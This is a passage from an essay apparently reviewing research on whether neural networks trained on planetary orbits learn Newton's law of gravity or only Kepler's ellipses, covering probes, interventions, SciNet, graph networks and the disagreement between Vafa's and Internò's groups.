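Suppose a transformer predicts a planet's motion well in thousands of simulated solar systems, and a researcher suspects that some of its activations represent the force on the planet. If the planet is light, its own mass cancels out of its motion, so she should look for the acceleration GM/r² rather than the force.

A probe will very probably find it, for an uninteresting reason. When the time steps are short,

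acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

and this is a weighted sum. Any network that has worked out the next position, whether by forces, ellipses or circles, and still carries the last two positions will pass the test. A good reading near the output therefore means little. It would mean more in an early layer, at a point where no probe can yet read the next position.

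The researcher next compares a probe on the activations with a probe on the raw inputs. The same formula, applied to the last three recorded positions, gives the acceleration one step ago, so the comparison is fair only if the raw-input probe sees at least three positions. The activation probe must then do better by recovering the current acceleration. Internò and colleagues keep the network's weights frozen during probing and report a correlation with the true force of 0.91 from an orbit transformer's activations and 0.45 from raw inputs.

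Those figures come from systems outside the training range, which is the right place to test. The researcher can fit her probe on light stars, fix its weights, and apply it to a star twice as heavy as the heaviest of them. At any given distance, the reading should be twice what it was for that heaviest star. She must check the size of the readings as well as their correlation with the true values, because readings that were all half the correct size would still correlate perfectly. But even a correct reading may be a by-product of a correct forecast, rather than something the network used to make it.

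So she has to change the acceleration inside the network and see whether the forecast changes as Newton's law predicts. If she doubles it for one week-long step of the Earth's orbit, the next predicted position should move about 2.2 million kilometres closer to the Sun. That is only about one cell of the grid on which Vafa and colleagues' transformer reports positions, so she would do better to keep the acceleration doubled at every step. A planet on the Earth's nearly circular path should then move into an ellipse that brings it as close as a third of its former distance from the Sun, and complete each orbit in 141 days instead of 365. She should make the change in an early layer, because in a late one she might merely be overwriting the answer. She should also try changing the length of the ellipse. If the forecast follows that change but not the change in acceleration, the network is using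 Kepler's model, however well a probe can read the force.

Her last test is an experimental version of Kitcher's demand. She could also train the network to estimate the star's mass or predict a comet's path, and see whether the same activations affect those answers. Doubling the acceleration at a known distance, for example, should double the estimated mass. If each task relied on a separate version of the acceleration, correct only within its own range, the network would have Newton's law only in Freeborn's fractured sense. Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe similarly gives a network small new tasks and examines how it extrapolates. Theory gives some reason to expect networks trained on many tasks to share variables between them. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, prove that under mild assumptions such networks recover the hidden variables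 behind their data, provided they are biased toward functions in which only a few variables interact at once. But the result is sensitive to the network's design, and a network trained only to predict planets has not had the other tasks that would encourage such sharing.

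## Have networks with built-in physics rediscovered the laws of the solar system?

Several research groups have trained networks on data about the planets' motion and reported that the networks rediscovered known results, Copernicus's Sun-centred angles in one case and Newton's law of gravity in another. The researchers knew the answers in advance and chose designs suited to finding them, though some supplied much more of the answer than others.

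### SciNet and the angles of Mars

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) describes SciNet, a network with a deliberately narrow middle. Its encoder compresses observations into a few numbers, and its decoder computes answers to questions about the system from those numbers alone. In one test, the encoder received fifty positions of a damped pendulum, and the decoder had to predict its position at another time. The middle held three numbers. After training, one tracked the damping strength, another tracked the spring stiffness, and the third hardly varied.

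This design also guarantees that the network uses whatever the middle contains, because the decoder has no other source of information about the system.

For the solar system, the encoder received the angles of Mars and the Sun as seen from the Earth at one moment and turned them into two numbers. To move forward a week, the network could only add a constant to each number. Training set the constants, which were the same every week. The decoder then turned the numbers back into angles seen from the Earth. The network was trained to forecast first 20 and later 50 weeks ahead, using 3,665 simulated weekly observations that covered Copernicus's lifetime. Its typical error was below 0.4 per cent of a full circle, or 1.4 degrees, which is about three times the width of the Moon as seen from the Earth.

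The researchers then plotted the two stored numbers against the angles of the Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. Each number was a weighted sum of those two angles.

The restriction to adding constants explains why. The simulated planets moved round the Sun in perfect circles at constant speed, so their angles seen from the Sun grew by a constant amount each week, 6.9 degrees for the Earth and 3.7 for Mars. Weighted sums of these angles also grow by a constant amount each week, so they fit the restriction equally well. Mars's angle seen from the Earth does not fit it, because Mars appears to move unevenly and, about every 26 months, stops and drifts backwards for some weeks. The encoder can find the angles seen from the Sun, or their sums, from a single pair of directions because the Earth lies inside Mars's orbit and a line of sight from the Earth crosses that orbit only once.

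The designers supplied the rule for how the quantities change, and the network found quantities that obey it. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a good representation is "a choice we have to make", and that some systems may have no quantities that change so simply. Mars's real orbit is an ellipse, so its direction from the Sun runs up to about 10.7 degrees ahead of or behind steady motion. A network with the same restriction would have to store the steadily growing angle M from the formula for circles, rather than the planet's actual direction.

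Greek astronomers also took steady circular motion as their working assumption, so the people in Flint's story might well have built SciNet. They could not have learned from it whether the Sun or the Earth was at the centre. The arrow from the Earth to Mars is the sum of an arrow from the Earth to the Sun and an arrow from the Sun to Mars. Adding these in the opposite order gives a large circle centred on the Earth, which the Sun-to-Mars arrow traces in 687 days, and a smaller circle carried around it, which the Earth-to-Sun arrow traces in a year. This is the simplest form of Ptolemy's scheme, and it uses the same two angles as Copernicus's.

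A later experiment has the same weakness. *Exploring fundamental laws of classical mechanics via predicting the orbits of planets* (2021) describes a recurrent network, the type Flint imagined, trained on positions relative to the Earth. The network did much better on new cases if its data included the Sun, which the paper treats as a hint that the solar system is Sun-centred. But Mars's motion around its small circle is also synchronised with the Sun in Ptolemy's Earth-centred scheme, so data on the Sun could help there too.

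### Calculator or discoverer?

Some journalists reported SciNet's result as an AI teaching itself the laws of physics. In Nautilus' *Are Neural Networks About to Reinvent Physics?* (2019), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that the network had extracted two numbers and that people had recognised them as angles seen from the Sun. They argued that nothing in the network identified these numbers as angles rather than masses or electric charges. In their view SciNet was "a calculator, not a discoverer", and its designers had done Copernicus's real work in advance.

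They also pointed out that the simulation left out the 1.8-degree tilt of Mars's orbit relative to the Earth's. Because of this tilt, Mars moves over the years across a strip of sky about four degrees wide. Measurements in Ptolemy's *Almagest* are mostly accurate to about a tenth of a degree, so any serious model of the time had to explain that motion. Khoo and colleagues later addressed part of this problem by extending their formula search to find that Mars's orbit lies in a plane and that the Sun is the better reference point.

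The physicist Mario Krenn was more favourable in *Physics Insights from Neural Networks*. He was impressed that SciNet had changed its point of view without explicit instruction, and he hoped such networks would give physicists ideas. He suggested training one on the rotation of galaxies, whose stars move faster than their visible mass can explain. Its middle layer might then show whether it had added unseen matter, altered the law of gravity, or done something else.

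Iten and colleagues called their cases "toy examples". They wanted to assume as little as possible about any particular system, and they accepted that their design did not yet perform as well as methods tailored to a specific system. Yet in their abstract they describe discovery "without making prior assumptions about the system", which is hard to reconcile with the rule they imposed on the planets. Marcus and Davis were right about that. They were also right that the network does not know what its numbers mean, but this does not count against Flint, who only needs the network to compute with the right quantities.

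Similar claims had met this objection before. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson presented a program that searched measurements for natural laws, supposedly with no physics built in. In *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, Hillar and Sommer (2012) examined how the program scored candidate formulas and concluded that the score incorporated laws of physics, including a consequence of Hamilton's equations, a later form of Newton's mechanics.

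### Newton's law from a graph network

SciNet contains nothing like a force, but *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) tried to recover the force law from the tracks of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The tracks ran from 1980 to 2013 in half-hour steps. The researchers trained their model on the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, and kept the last three for testing.

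They used a graph network, which treats each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link between two points. The method has five steps:

1. For each of the 465 pairs, a small network called the edge function takes in the displacement between the two bodies and one adjustable number for each body. It returns an arrow in space.
2. The program adds up the arrows that act on a body and divides the total by that body's adjustable number. The result is the predicted acceleration.
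3. Training adjusts the edge function and the bodies' numbers together until the predicted accelerations match those in the record. The Sun's number stays at 1, so the others are relative to it.
4. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces what the edge function does.
5. The researchers put the formula in place of the edge function and fit the bodies' numbers again.

The arrows represent forces, and the adjustable numbers represent masses. Out of more than a hundred million candidates, the search gave its highest score to Newton's law of gravitation, a pull along the line between the two bodies with strength G·m₁·m₂/r².

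The network was less accurate than the formula. Its accelerations were typically wrong by 4 or 5 per cent (an average squared relative error of about 0.2 per cent). When it predicted orbits step by step, they strayed from the true ones after several months. The formula with refitted masses was as accurate over the three test years as Newton's law with the correct masses.

The masses were wrong by 9.1 per cent on average after training and by 1.6 per cent after refitting. A planet's mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies, so the errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect the others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons.

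Lemos and colleagues had supplied a good deal:

- **Newton's second law.** Dividing the total arrow by the body's number is F = ma rearranged.
- **Newton's third law.** The program computes one arrow per pair and gives the other body its exact opposite.
- **Symmetry under shifts.** The network receives only displacements between bodies, so moving the whole solar system changes nothing.
- **Symmetry under rotations.** The researchers rotated the data at random at every training step, which discouraged the network from treating any direction as special.
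- **Forces between pairs.** Each arrow depends on two bodies only, and the arrows simply add up.

They also gave the network the logarithm of each distance and had it output the logarithm of each force. On logarithmic scales, an inverse-square law is a straight line, log F = constant − 2·log r, which is far easier for a network to learn than a steep curve.

With all this in place, the network could hardly have learned Kepler's model. It received no past positions to fit an ellipse to, and it had to turn the bodies' present arrangement into accelerations, as a Newtonian model does. The remaining unknowns were the masses, the constant G, and how the force depends on distance and mass. Flint's astronomers could not have built this network, because they did not have the second law.

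The tracks came from NASA's Horizons service, which calculates positions from a gravitational model fitted to observations. The network was therefore trained on positions calculated with Newton's law, with small corrections from Einstein's theory, rather than on raw observations.

Lemos and colleagues are open about most of what they built in. They write that the rediscovery "was only possible through the use of inductive biases", and that nobody can discover a theory without making some assumptions. They present the method as a way to make parts of a scientist's work more efficient, and the formulas it returns as candidates for further testing. Still, the result shows that training can fill in a missing law and estimate hidden masses at the same time, when the surrounding framework is correct.

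### Supplying less

Later systems were designed to start with less built-in physics. The most ambitious is *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025), a program that starts with no concept of mass, force or energy. It works through 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs, slopes and orbiting bodies. In each trial, it picks an experiment and a few known concepts, then searches for combinations of those concepts that stay constant or equal zero. Combinations that stay constant become new concepts that it can use in later trials. A small neural network helps choose the concepts for each trial, but the program writes the concepts and laws themselves as formulas.

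The program defined mass, for example, by how far a ball stretches a spring it hangs from. In other runs it used how fast the ball oscillates on a spring, and it could recognise that the two definitions give the same number. It found that kinetic energy stays constant when balls collide but not when springs are involved, so it added a term for the spring to keep the total constant. Similar steps led to energy conservation, Newton's second law and the law of gravitation. An average run produced about 90 concepts and 50 general laws.

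Fang and colleagues still supplied the types of object, their coordinates, the distances and a clock. They also supplied the operations that formulas could use, including rates of change, which the program needed to define velocity and acceleration. They supplied experiments too, whereas astronomers can only observe the planets. The program treats planets as balls, so by its own definition it could find the mass of a simulated planet by hanging it from a spring.

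*Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) stays closer to the historical route. Its system looks for simple relations and then combines them. One is Kepler's third law for circular orbits, T² = k·R³, where T is the period, R the radius and k a constant. Another is the force that keeps a body of mass m on a circle, F = 4π²·m·R/T². Substituting the first into the second gives

F = 4π²·m/(k·R²)

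which falls off with the square of the distance. The researchers stress that nothing in their data presupposed this form. But they had calculated the values of F with Newton's second law, so the system received force as a ready-made quantity to explain.

Choosing the coordinates is just as hard to leave to the machine. In *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman*, Shah, Khoo and colleagues (2025) looked for the formula that describes how far the Moon runs ahead of or behind steady motion. Their search recovered it to a first approximation after they had prepared the data and limited the possible formulas to suit the physics. They describe relying on experts to pick the coordinates as a key limitation and propose a way to automate that step.

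Of these systems, AI-Newton comes closest to discovery without prompting, because its designers didn't build in the concepts of force or mass. But they programmed it to look for short formulas and quantities that stay constant, which is much of what a physicist would try. Training a network to predict the next position includes no such instruction.

### Built to be read

All of these discoveries would have been hard to miss. SciNet's designers had two numbers to examine, Lemos and colleagues knew which part of their network would contain the force, and AI-Newton writes its results as formulas. Even so, Iten and colleagues recognised SciNet's numbers by comparing them with angles they already had in mind. They warn that in more complex cases a network may form entirely new representations that people would struggle to draw any physical insight from.

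An earlier version of the graph-network method shows how much a network's readability depends on its design. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained graph networks to predict the accelerations of simulated particles. As in the later work on the solar system, an edge function computes a "message" for each pair of particles, and the network adds up the messages that reach each particle. In some networks, each message had 100 numbers. In others, it had only as many numbers as the space had dimensions, or it had 100 but training penalised large values, which pushes most of them towards zero.

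The researchers then took the most variable numbers in the messages, two of them for particles moving in a plane, and checked how closely each matched a weighted sum of the true force's components. The table gives the R² for three of the simulated forces, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Force between particles in a plane | 100 numbers | 2 numbers | 100 numbers with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity (1/r²) | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
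| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When each message has only two numbers, the summed messages can determine the total force only if those numbers are the force's components or a simple mixture of them. With a hundred, the same information can be spread across many numbers, alongside others that the rest of the network does not use. The score of 0.004 therefore does not show that the force was missing. If such a network predicts the accelerations well, its summed messages must determine the total force in some form, and the search missed it because it covered only the two most prominent numbers.

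Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Flint's story. The network's layout follows Newton's mechanics, and its designers could not see the force where they looked for it. But the force was hidden only from a simple test, and they knew how to make it visible. The penalty also improved predictions in most of the simulations. It failed for electric charges, where limiting the messages to two numbers worked, but nobody knows the right number of components in a subject where the law is unknown.

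Cranmer and colleagues tried one such subject by training a graph network on 215,854 simulated halos (clumps of dark matter) to predict the density around each halo from the halos nearby. With the penalty, only one number in each message carried information. The search produced a new formula from the network, with an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand. When the researchers repeated the work without the densest fifth of the halos and then tested on the omitted halos, the network's error was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.089.

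The researchers could explain why the formula gives more weight to heavier and nearer neighbours. Its other differences from the hand-made version were "less clear", and they left those for a later study.

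## Did a general-purpose transformer trained on orbits learn Newton's law?

Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second and third laws into their graph network before training it, but Vafa and colleagues built no physical laws into their transformer. It was designed like a small language model, with no part reserved for forces or masses, and had to learn even which positions lie close together. After testing it, they concluded that it predicted orbits extremely well without having learned Newton's mechanics. Internò and colleagues repeated the experiment in early 2026 and disagreed, arguing that the network had learned a good deal about gravity and that the test had destroyed that knowledge.

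### Ten million solar systems

Each simulated solar system had one star, between half and five times the Sun's mass, and one to ten planets. Its record listed the positions of the star and the planets in turn, at intervals of a week or six months, up to 1,000 positions in all, but no masses or velocities. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 cells and gave every cell its own symbol, so the network could predict a position as a language model predicts a word. They also tried plain numbers, which worked less well. The training data contained 10 million records and 20 billion symbols, and the network had 109 million weights.

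The network's predictions reached an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming a planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

A model could have predicted these orbits using only Kepler's ellipses. Vafa and colleagues left out the pulls between planets, because planets are so much lighter than stars, and calculated each path by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any moment. Every planet in the data therefore followed a perfect ellipse. The stars had different masses, but a Keplerian model could account for that by inferring each planet's period from its past positions.

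*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives the general rule that a low prediction error is evidence that a model has recovered a law only if the available experiments can distinguish that law from competing ones. Data from planets on perfect ellipses can't distinguish Newton's law from Kepler's, so Vafa and colleagues needed a different kind of test.

### A hundred invented tasks

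They examined how the network learns a new task. A learner that sees only a few examples has to extrapolate, and many different extrapolations fit the examples equally well. The ones it produces show its inductive bias, which is its tendency to favour some patterns over others. If a network has organised what it has learned around Newton's variables, it should tend to extrapolate using functions of those variables.

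The idea is easiest to follow in a system with a limited number of states, such as the game Othello, where Vafa and colleagues also tried it. The researcher randomly labels each possible board yes or no, trains the network on a few labelled games, and tests it on others. When the researcher repeats this with new random labels, the network should always give the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, but often give different answers for sequences that lead to different boards.

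Two planets almost never have exactly the same state, so the orbit version asks about closeness instead. The state here consists of six numbers: the masses of the planet and the star, two coordinates for the planet's position relative to the star, and two for its velocity. The test, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe, goes as follows:

1. Take records from 100 solar systems, pick one moment in each, and calculate the state.
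2. Invent a quantity by adding up the six numbers with random weights, and label the 100 moments with it.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network to output this quantity. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on new examples, here with all its weights free to change.
4. Repeat with other records and other random weights to get 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Give all the copies the same 2,000 new inputs, and measure how far apart their answers are for each pair of inputs.
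6. Do the same with a comparison model that receives the true state, and check whether the pairs it treats alike are also the pairs the network treats alike.

They mostly were not. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for very similar ones.

In a board game, this test depends only on whether two histories lead to the same state, so it doesn't matter how the network encodes that state. In the orbit version, the encoding can affect the result, because all the tasks are weighted sums of Newton's variables. Suppose a network stored the size, shape and orientation of each ellipse and the planet's place on it. Those values would be enough to describe the planet's motion, but the network would have to learn a complicated conversion into positions and velocities from only 100 examples. The poor result is therefore good evidence that the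 network did not have Newton's variables in a readily usable form, but weaker evidence against an orderly model of some other kind.

### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network could predict forces. They fine-tuned it on the eight planets of the real solar system, using the true force at one per cent of the moments, and had it predict the rest. They scaled the forces so that the largest force on each planet was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. With this scaling, the right answer for a planet on a nearly circular orbit, such as Venus, is little more than an arrow of constant length that points at the Sun, but the network still predicted the forces poorly.

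For a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems, each with one star and one planet. They then drew five random samples of 1,000 points, which they call galaxies, from its predictions for other systems and ran symbolic regression on each sample. In the formulas below, m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass and r the distance between them.

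| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |
| Comparison model, all five | m₁·m₂/r² |

Three of the network's five formulas do not contain distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on piecemeal heuristics and behaves as if it had a different law of gravity for each sample. The second claim is too strong, because all five samples are random draws from the predictions of one fine-tuned network. Much the same mixture of rules therefore produced the predictions in each sample. More likely, the predictions follow no short formula, and the search found a different bad fit each time. That is still evidence against the network applying Newton's law.

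The comparison model is a lookup that finds the two labelled cases whose true states are closest to the new one and averages their forces. It uses no physical law, yet symbolic regression on its answers returned Newton's formula every time. A network could therefore pass this test just by sorting situations according to their true state, so a pass would not have shown that it computes forces.

Unlike the network, the lookup also received the planet's mass, which affects the force but not the path of a light planet. The mass would otherwise show only in a small movement of the star. At ten times the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, even the heaviest planet in these simulations would shift the star by less than one cell of the grid. A network that had learned the law of gravity perfectly could therefore work out the planet's acceleration but usually not the force on it. Vafa and colleagues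 reduced this problem by including two labelled moments from every test system, but the network could benefit only by memorising something about each of a thousand systems.

The forces also varied enormously, because the planets' masses varied by a factor of 10,000 and the squares of their distances from their stars by a factor of about 10,000. When training minimises squared error, a few heavy planets close to their stars account for most of the error, so a network can score fairly well while getting most forces badly wrong. The lookup does not have this problem because it copies its answers from similar cases.

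Vafa and colleagues partly addressed the objection about mass by training a new transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, with positions measured from the point that both orbit. The heavier body moves less, so the ratio of the masses can be calculated from the positions, and their sum from the speed of the orbit. The transformer's inductive bias was still poor, even when the researchers tested it only on the remaining moments of records for which it had already seen two answers. Symbolic regression on the forces it predicted gave m₁/exp(r). However, these bodies had at most a hundredth of the Sun's mass, so they moved very slowly. An orbit of typical size would take nearly a thousand years, but the longest records cover about 250, so it would have been hard to infer the masses accurately from many of the records.

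### Language models on the same problem

Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the force test on three large language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the rest. The researchers labelled the force values "outcomes" and did not tell the models that they were forces.

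Newton's law is not hard to find in such data if one thinks to look for it. In the example prompt printed by Vafa and colleagues, multiplying each outcome by the square of the planet's distance gives about 0.0212. Dividing 0.0212 by the square of the final distance gives about 0.000032 for the last outcome. Most of the models' answers were still poor, and symbolic regression on them did not recover the law.

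The models' training text contained many statements of Newton's law, so the experiment tested whether they would recognise that it applied. It covered only three models and five solar systems, and the models' makers have since released much stronger ones, so the result is a poor guide to what language models can do now. Vafa presents the method mainly as a way to compare models on problems whose answers people know. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* he describes it as "a kind of test bed" that could show how far to trust a model where nobody knows the answer.

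### Reading the frozen network

Internò and colleagues object that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. Their method, PhyIP, leaves the network's weights unchanged and fits a linear probe to the activations at one layer to estimate the force at the next time step. The probe must use the same weights at every time step. The direction of the force changes as the planet orbits, so a probe with separate weights for each step could compute some of the physics itself. The researchers then test the probe on systems outside the training range and run symbolic regression on its outputs.

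On 50 such test sets, they compared several ways of getting the force out of the network:

| Method | Average error | Correlation with true force |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on frozen activations (PhyIP) | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Small nonlinear network on frozen activations | 22.5% | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 81.5% | 0.05 |

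Their case rests mainly on the contrast between 0.91 and 0.05. If a plain weighted sum can recover most of the force from the original network, then the fine-tuned network's failure doesn't show that the original contained no information about force. They saw the same contrast for the real solar system. The fine-tuned network's force on Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true one, which amounts to repulsive gravity. The linear probe did well on most planets. The exceptions were Venus, where its correlation dropped to about 0.4, and Uranus, where it got the pattern of the force roughly right but the size wrong by about 70 per cent.

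So the network holds information about force, but there are good reasons to doubt that this information is Newton's law. The correlation of 0.91 that Internò and colleagues found corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83. Liu and colleagues read force with an R² of about 0.9 from transformers that appeared to be fitting ellipses, so a Keplerian network could be expected to give readings at least as good.

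A linear probe for the force worked best at the tenth of the network's twelve blocks and worse in the early ones, which also fits this explanation. By the tenth block the network may well have computed the planet's next position, which together with the last two positions gives the acceleration. The researchers chose this block by comparing all the blocks on the same 50 test sets, which makes the reported score slightly too favourable.

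The raw inputs scored much lower, which suggests that the network had computed something useful from them. How much it contributed depends on which inputs the raw-input probe received. In their fluid experiments, Internò and colleagues define this baseline as a regression on the input at a single moment. If they did the same for orbits, the probe received only one position, and no weighted sum of two coordinates can reproduce an inverse-square force. The frozen activations could include information from the whole record.

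### The inverse-square term

Internò and colleagues' strongest claim is that symbolic regression on the probe's readings recovered the inverse-square law. The best formula was

F ≈ 0.1/r² + sin(…)

where they do not print what is inside the sine. They describe the first term as recovered physics and the second as residual noise.

A sine can take any value between −1 and 1. If r is in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun, the inverse-square term is 0.1 at the Earth and less than 0.004 at Jupiter. Unless the sine stays very close to zero, it will determine the predicted force across most of a solar system. The researchers report that the leftover part vanishes, but this can't be checked from the printed formula, which also doesn't visibly include either mass.

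They also list two simpler formulas that the search found for the same readings:

F ≈ 1/(1/r + 1.16)

F ≈ sin(sin(sin(0.07·r) + 0.48))

In the first of these, the force always grows with distance, and in the second it grows out to about 22 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, beyond the orbit of Uranus, whereas gravity weakens with distance. The search produced seven candidates, and the researchers picked the best by a score that balances accuracy against length. The winning formula forecasts forces on new orbits much better than the one from the fine-tuned network. Still, this is a weak recovery of Newton's law, because the law appears only beside an unexplained term, and simpler fits to the same numbers have the force growing with distance. By comparison, Vafa and colleagues' lookup gave the exact law five times out of five.

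### What fine-tuning did to the network

To find out why fine-tuning failed, Internò and colleagues compared the network before and after it. The early layers had hardly changed. In the deeper layers, the weights had changed by about 10 per cent, and the similarity between the old and new activations was below 0.2, where 1 means identical. The researchers then took the 20 per cent of units in each layer that had changed most and looked for the single unit that correlated best with each physical quantity. The best correlation fell by about 0.15 for speed and for distance from the star, but did not fall for mass.

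They call this a targeted erasure of speed and radius, and argue that the fine-tuned network could no longer express an inverse-square law because it had lost the distance. A drop of 0.15 is weak evidence for this. The distance may survive in units that changed less, or in combinations of units, where their own linear probe had found the force. The measurements do show that fine-tuning greatly altered the deeper layers and made some relevant quantities harder to find there.

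Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data. They say every star in it had exactly the mass of the Sun and most forces were close to 1, so the network could ignore how force depends on the star without becoming less accurate. This is a fair criticism of Vafa and colleagues' experiment with the real solar system, where all the planets orbit the same star and the researchers had scaled the forces. It doesn't apply to the five formulas, which came from thousands of systems with stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. Yet the nonsensical formula that Internò and colleagues compare with their own is one of those five, the one for Galaxy 1.

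Their comparison also changes both the method and the training data. According to their list of settings, the linear probe learned from 10,000 trajectories drawn from the network's training range, while the fine-tuned network learned from the narrow set. Some of the gap between 0.91 and 0.05 may therefore come from the labels rather than from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a copy of the network on the probe's 10,000 trajectories would separate the two effects. Their criticism also doesn't address the hundred invented tasks. They use the name "inductive bias probe" for fine-tuning on force, which Vafa and colleagues did as a follow-up.

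### The same method on gases

Internò and colleagues' experiments with simulated gases suggest that fine-tuning is not always destructive. They trained networks to predict how a gas changes from one moment to the next, then tried to read the gas's total internal energy from the networks. For a turbulent layer of gas, the average error was 36.9 per cent with a linear probe and 41.2 per cent with full fine-tuning. For the outer layers of a red supergiant, a very large cool star, the errors were 18.2 and 21.1 per cent. Fine-tuning did slightly worse in both cases, but not nearly as badly as it did on orbits.

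These successes are also weaker evidence of learned physics than they first appear. In the turbulent gas, the internal energy is simply 1.5 times the pressure, which the network receives as an input. A probe that multiplied the input pressure by 1.5 would have been nearly right without any network, missing only the change during one time step. The raw-input baseline did badly, with an error of 58.5 per cent, but it had to learn a separate weight for every grid point from very few simulations, whereas the probe on the activations used the same weights everywhere.

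For the supergiant, the network did not receive the energy or a simple multiple of it. Symbolic regression gave

E ≈ 1.45P + 0.42·ρ·v²

where P is the pressure, ρ the density and v the speed at which gas moves outwards or inwards. The researchers interpret the second term as a correction for the kinetic energy of rising and sinking gas. It has the right units for an energy, but internal energy does not include the energy of bulk motion, so the term may only reflect a correlation in the simulations.

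The supernova simulations are better evidence for their warning. In those simulations, full fine-tuning raised the correlation with the true energy from about 0.2 to 0.71, although no network had learned to predict the explosions. In the orbit dispute, though, this effect would have made the transformer's results look better, because fine-tuning allowed it to learn about force from scratch, and it still did badly.

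### Holding a force and using it

The two groups' results are compatible because they measured different things. Vafa and colleagues measured how the network generalises when it learns a new task from limited data, and found that it does not do so as Newton's mechanics would suggest. Internò and colleagues measured what a simple function can read from the network without further training, and found an approximate force. Similarly, a person might know all the facts needed to solve a problem and still not see that they apply.

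Neither measurement gives much support to Flint's claim that the network has discovered Newtonian mechanics. His astronomers would want knowledge that carries over to new questions, and this network's didn't. Internò and colleagues are right that this doesn't prove the knowledge was absent. But the law is in the network only if the force helps produce its forecasts, and a probe can't show that it does.

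A model can store the exact state of a system and still have the wrong rule for how that state changes. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) built a model of a pole balancing on a moving cart that stored the system's exact state, then added errors only to the rule for the next state. Probes still read the current state perfectly however large the errors became, while the model's forecasts drifted away from the truth. A perfect reading of the state is therefore no evidence that the model has the right rule, and an approximate reading of a force is little more, since any good forecast implies that force.

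Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, directly tested whether networks use the physical quantities that can be read from their activations. They trained small networks, with fewer than 100,000 weights each, to take the position and velocity of a body moving under an inverse-square force and predict its next state. A linear probe could read the body's angular momentum with an R² of 0.99 and its energy with an R² of 0.80. They then overwrote each quantity with its value from a different orbit and had the network make one prediction. The change in the prediction had almost no correlation with the change in the quantity (0.04 for angular momentum and −0.02 for energy). A separate readout, trained to recover the quantity from the same activations, did respond to the swap, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.39. So the swap had changed the stored information, but the network didn't use that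 information in its prediction. They found the same pattern for kinetic energy in Poseidon-B, a ready-made model of fluid flow with 158 million weights.

This doesn't settle whether a network uses force. A network that already has the position and velocity doesn't need the energy, but it would need the acceleration for a Newtonian calculation. The researchers also overwrote only one direction in the activations, and networks often hold several copies of the same information. But their result does show that a quantity can give a reading of 0.99 and still play no detectable part in the forecast.

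Christou and colleagues came closer to the original experiment in November 2026. They trained transformers of almost the same size, with the same 7,000 cells, on 100,000 single-planet orbits, and then fine-tuned them on the force at 25 moments per orbit. During the first stage of training, some of the networks also had to predict how their own activations would change as a planet moved. In some versions this helped the network learn forces during fine-tuning, including the direction of the force on more elongated orbits and around stars of other masses. How well a network learns about force from fine-tuning therefore depends partly on its earlier training, as Vafa and colleagues assumed. But better estimates of the acceleration did not automatically improve long forecasts, though one would expect them to if the forecasts depended on those estimates.

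The missing experiment is to change the force signal inside the original network and see whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly. Neither Vafa and colleagues nor Internò and colleagues did this, and nobody else seems to have done it since. As of December 2026, Vafa's group does not appear to have published a reply to the criticism. For now, everything the two groups found is what one would expect from a network that continues ellipses and encodes an approximate force as a by-product.

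## What decides whether a network learns Kepler's model or Newton's?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and colleagues asked why Vafa and colleagues' transformer had not learned Newton's law and what would make a transformer learn it. They varied how positions were fed into the network, how robust it was to its own errors, and how many past positions it could use. The number of past positions determined whether the network learned Kepler's model or Newton's.

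### Positions as symbols

Vafa and colleagues' transformer receives each coordinate as one of 7,000 cells and represents each cell by a list of 768 numbers. The lists start out random, so those of neighbouring cells are at first no more alike than those of cells at opposite ends of the grid. The network has to learn from the data which cells are close together.

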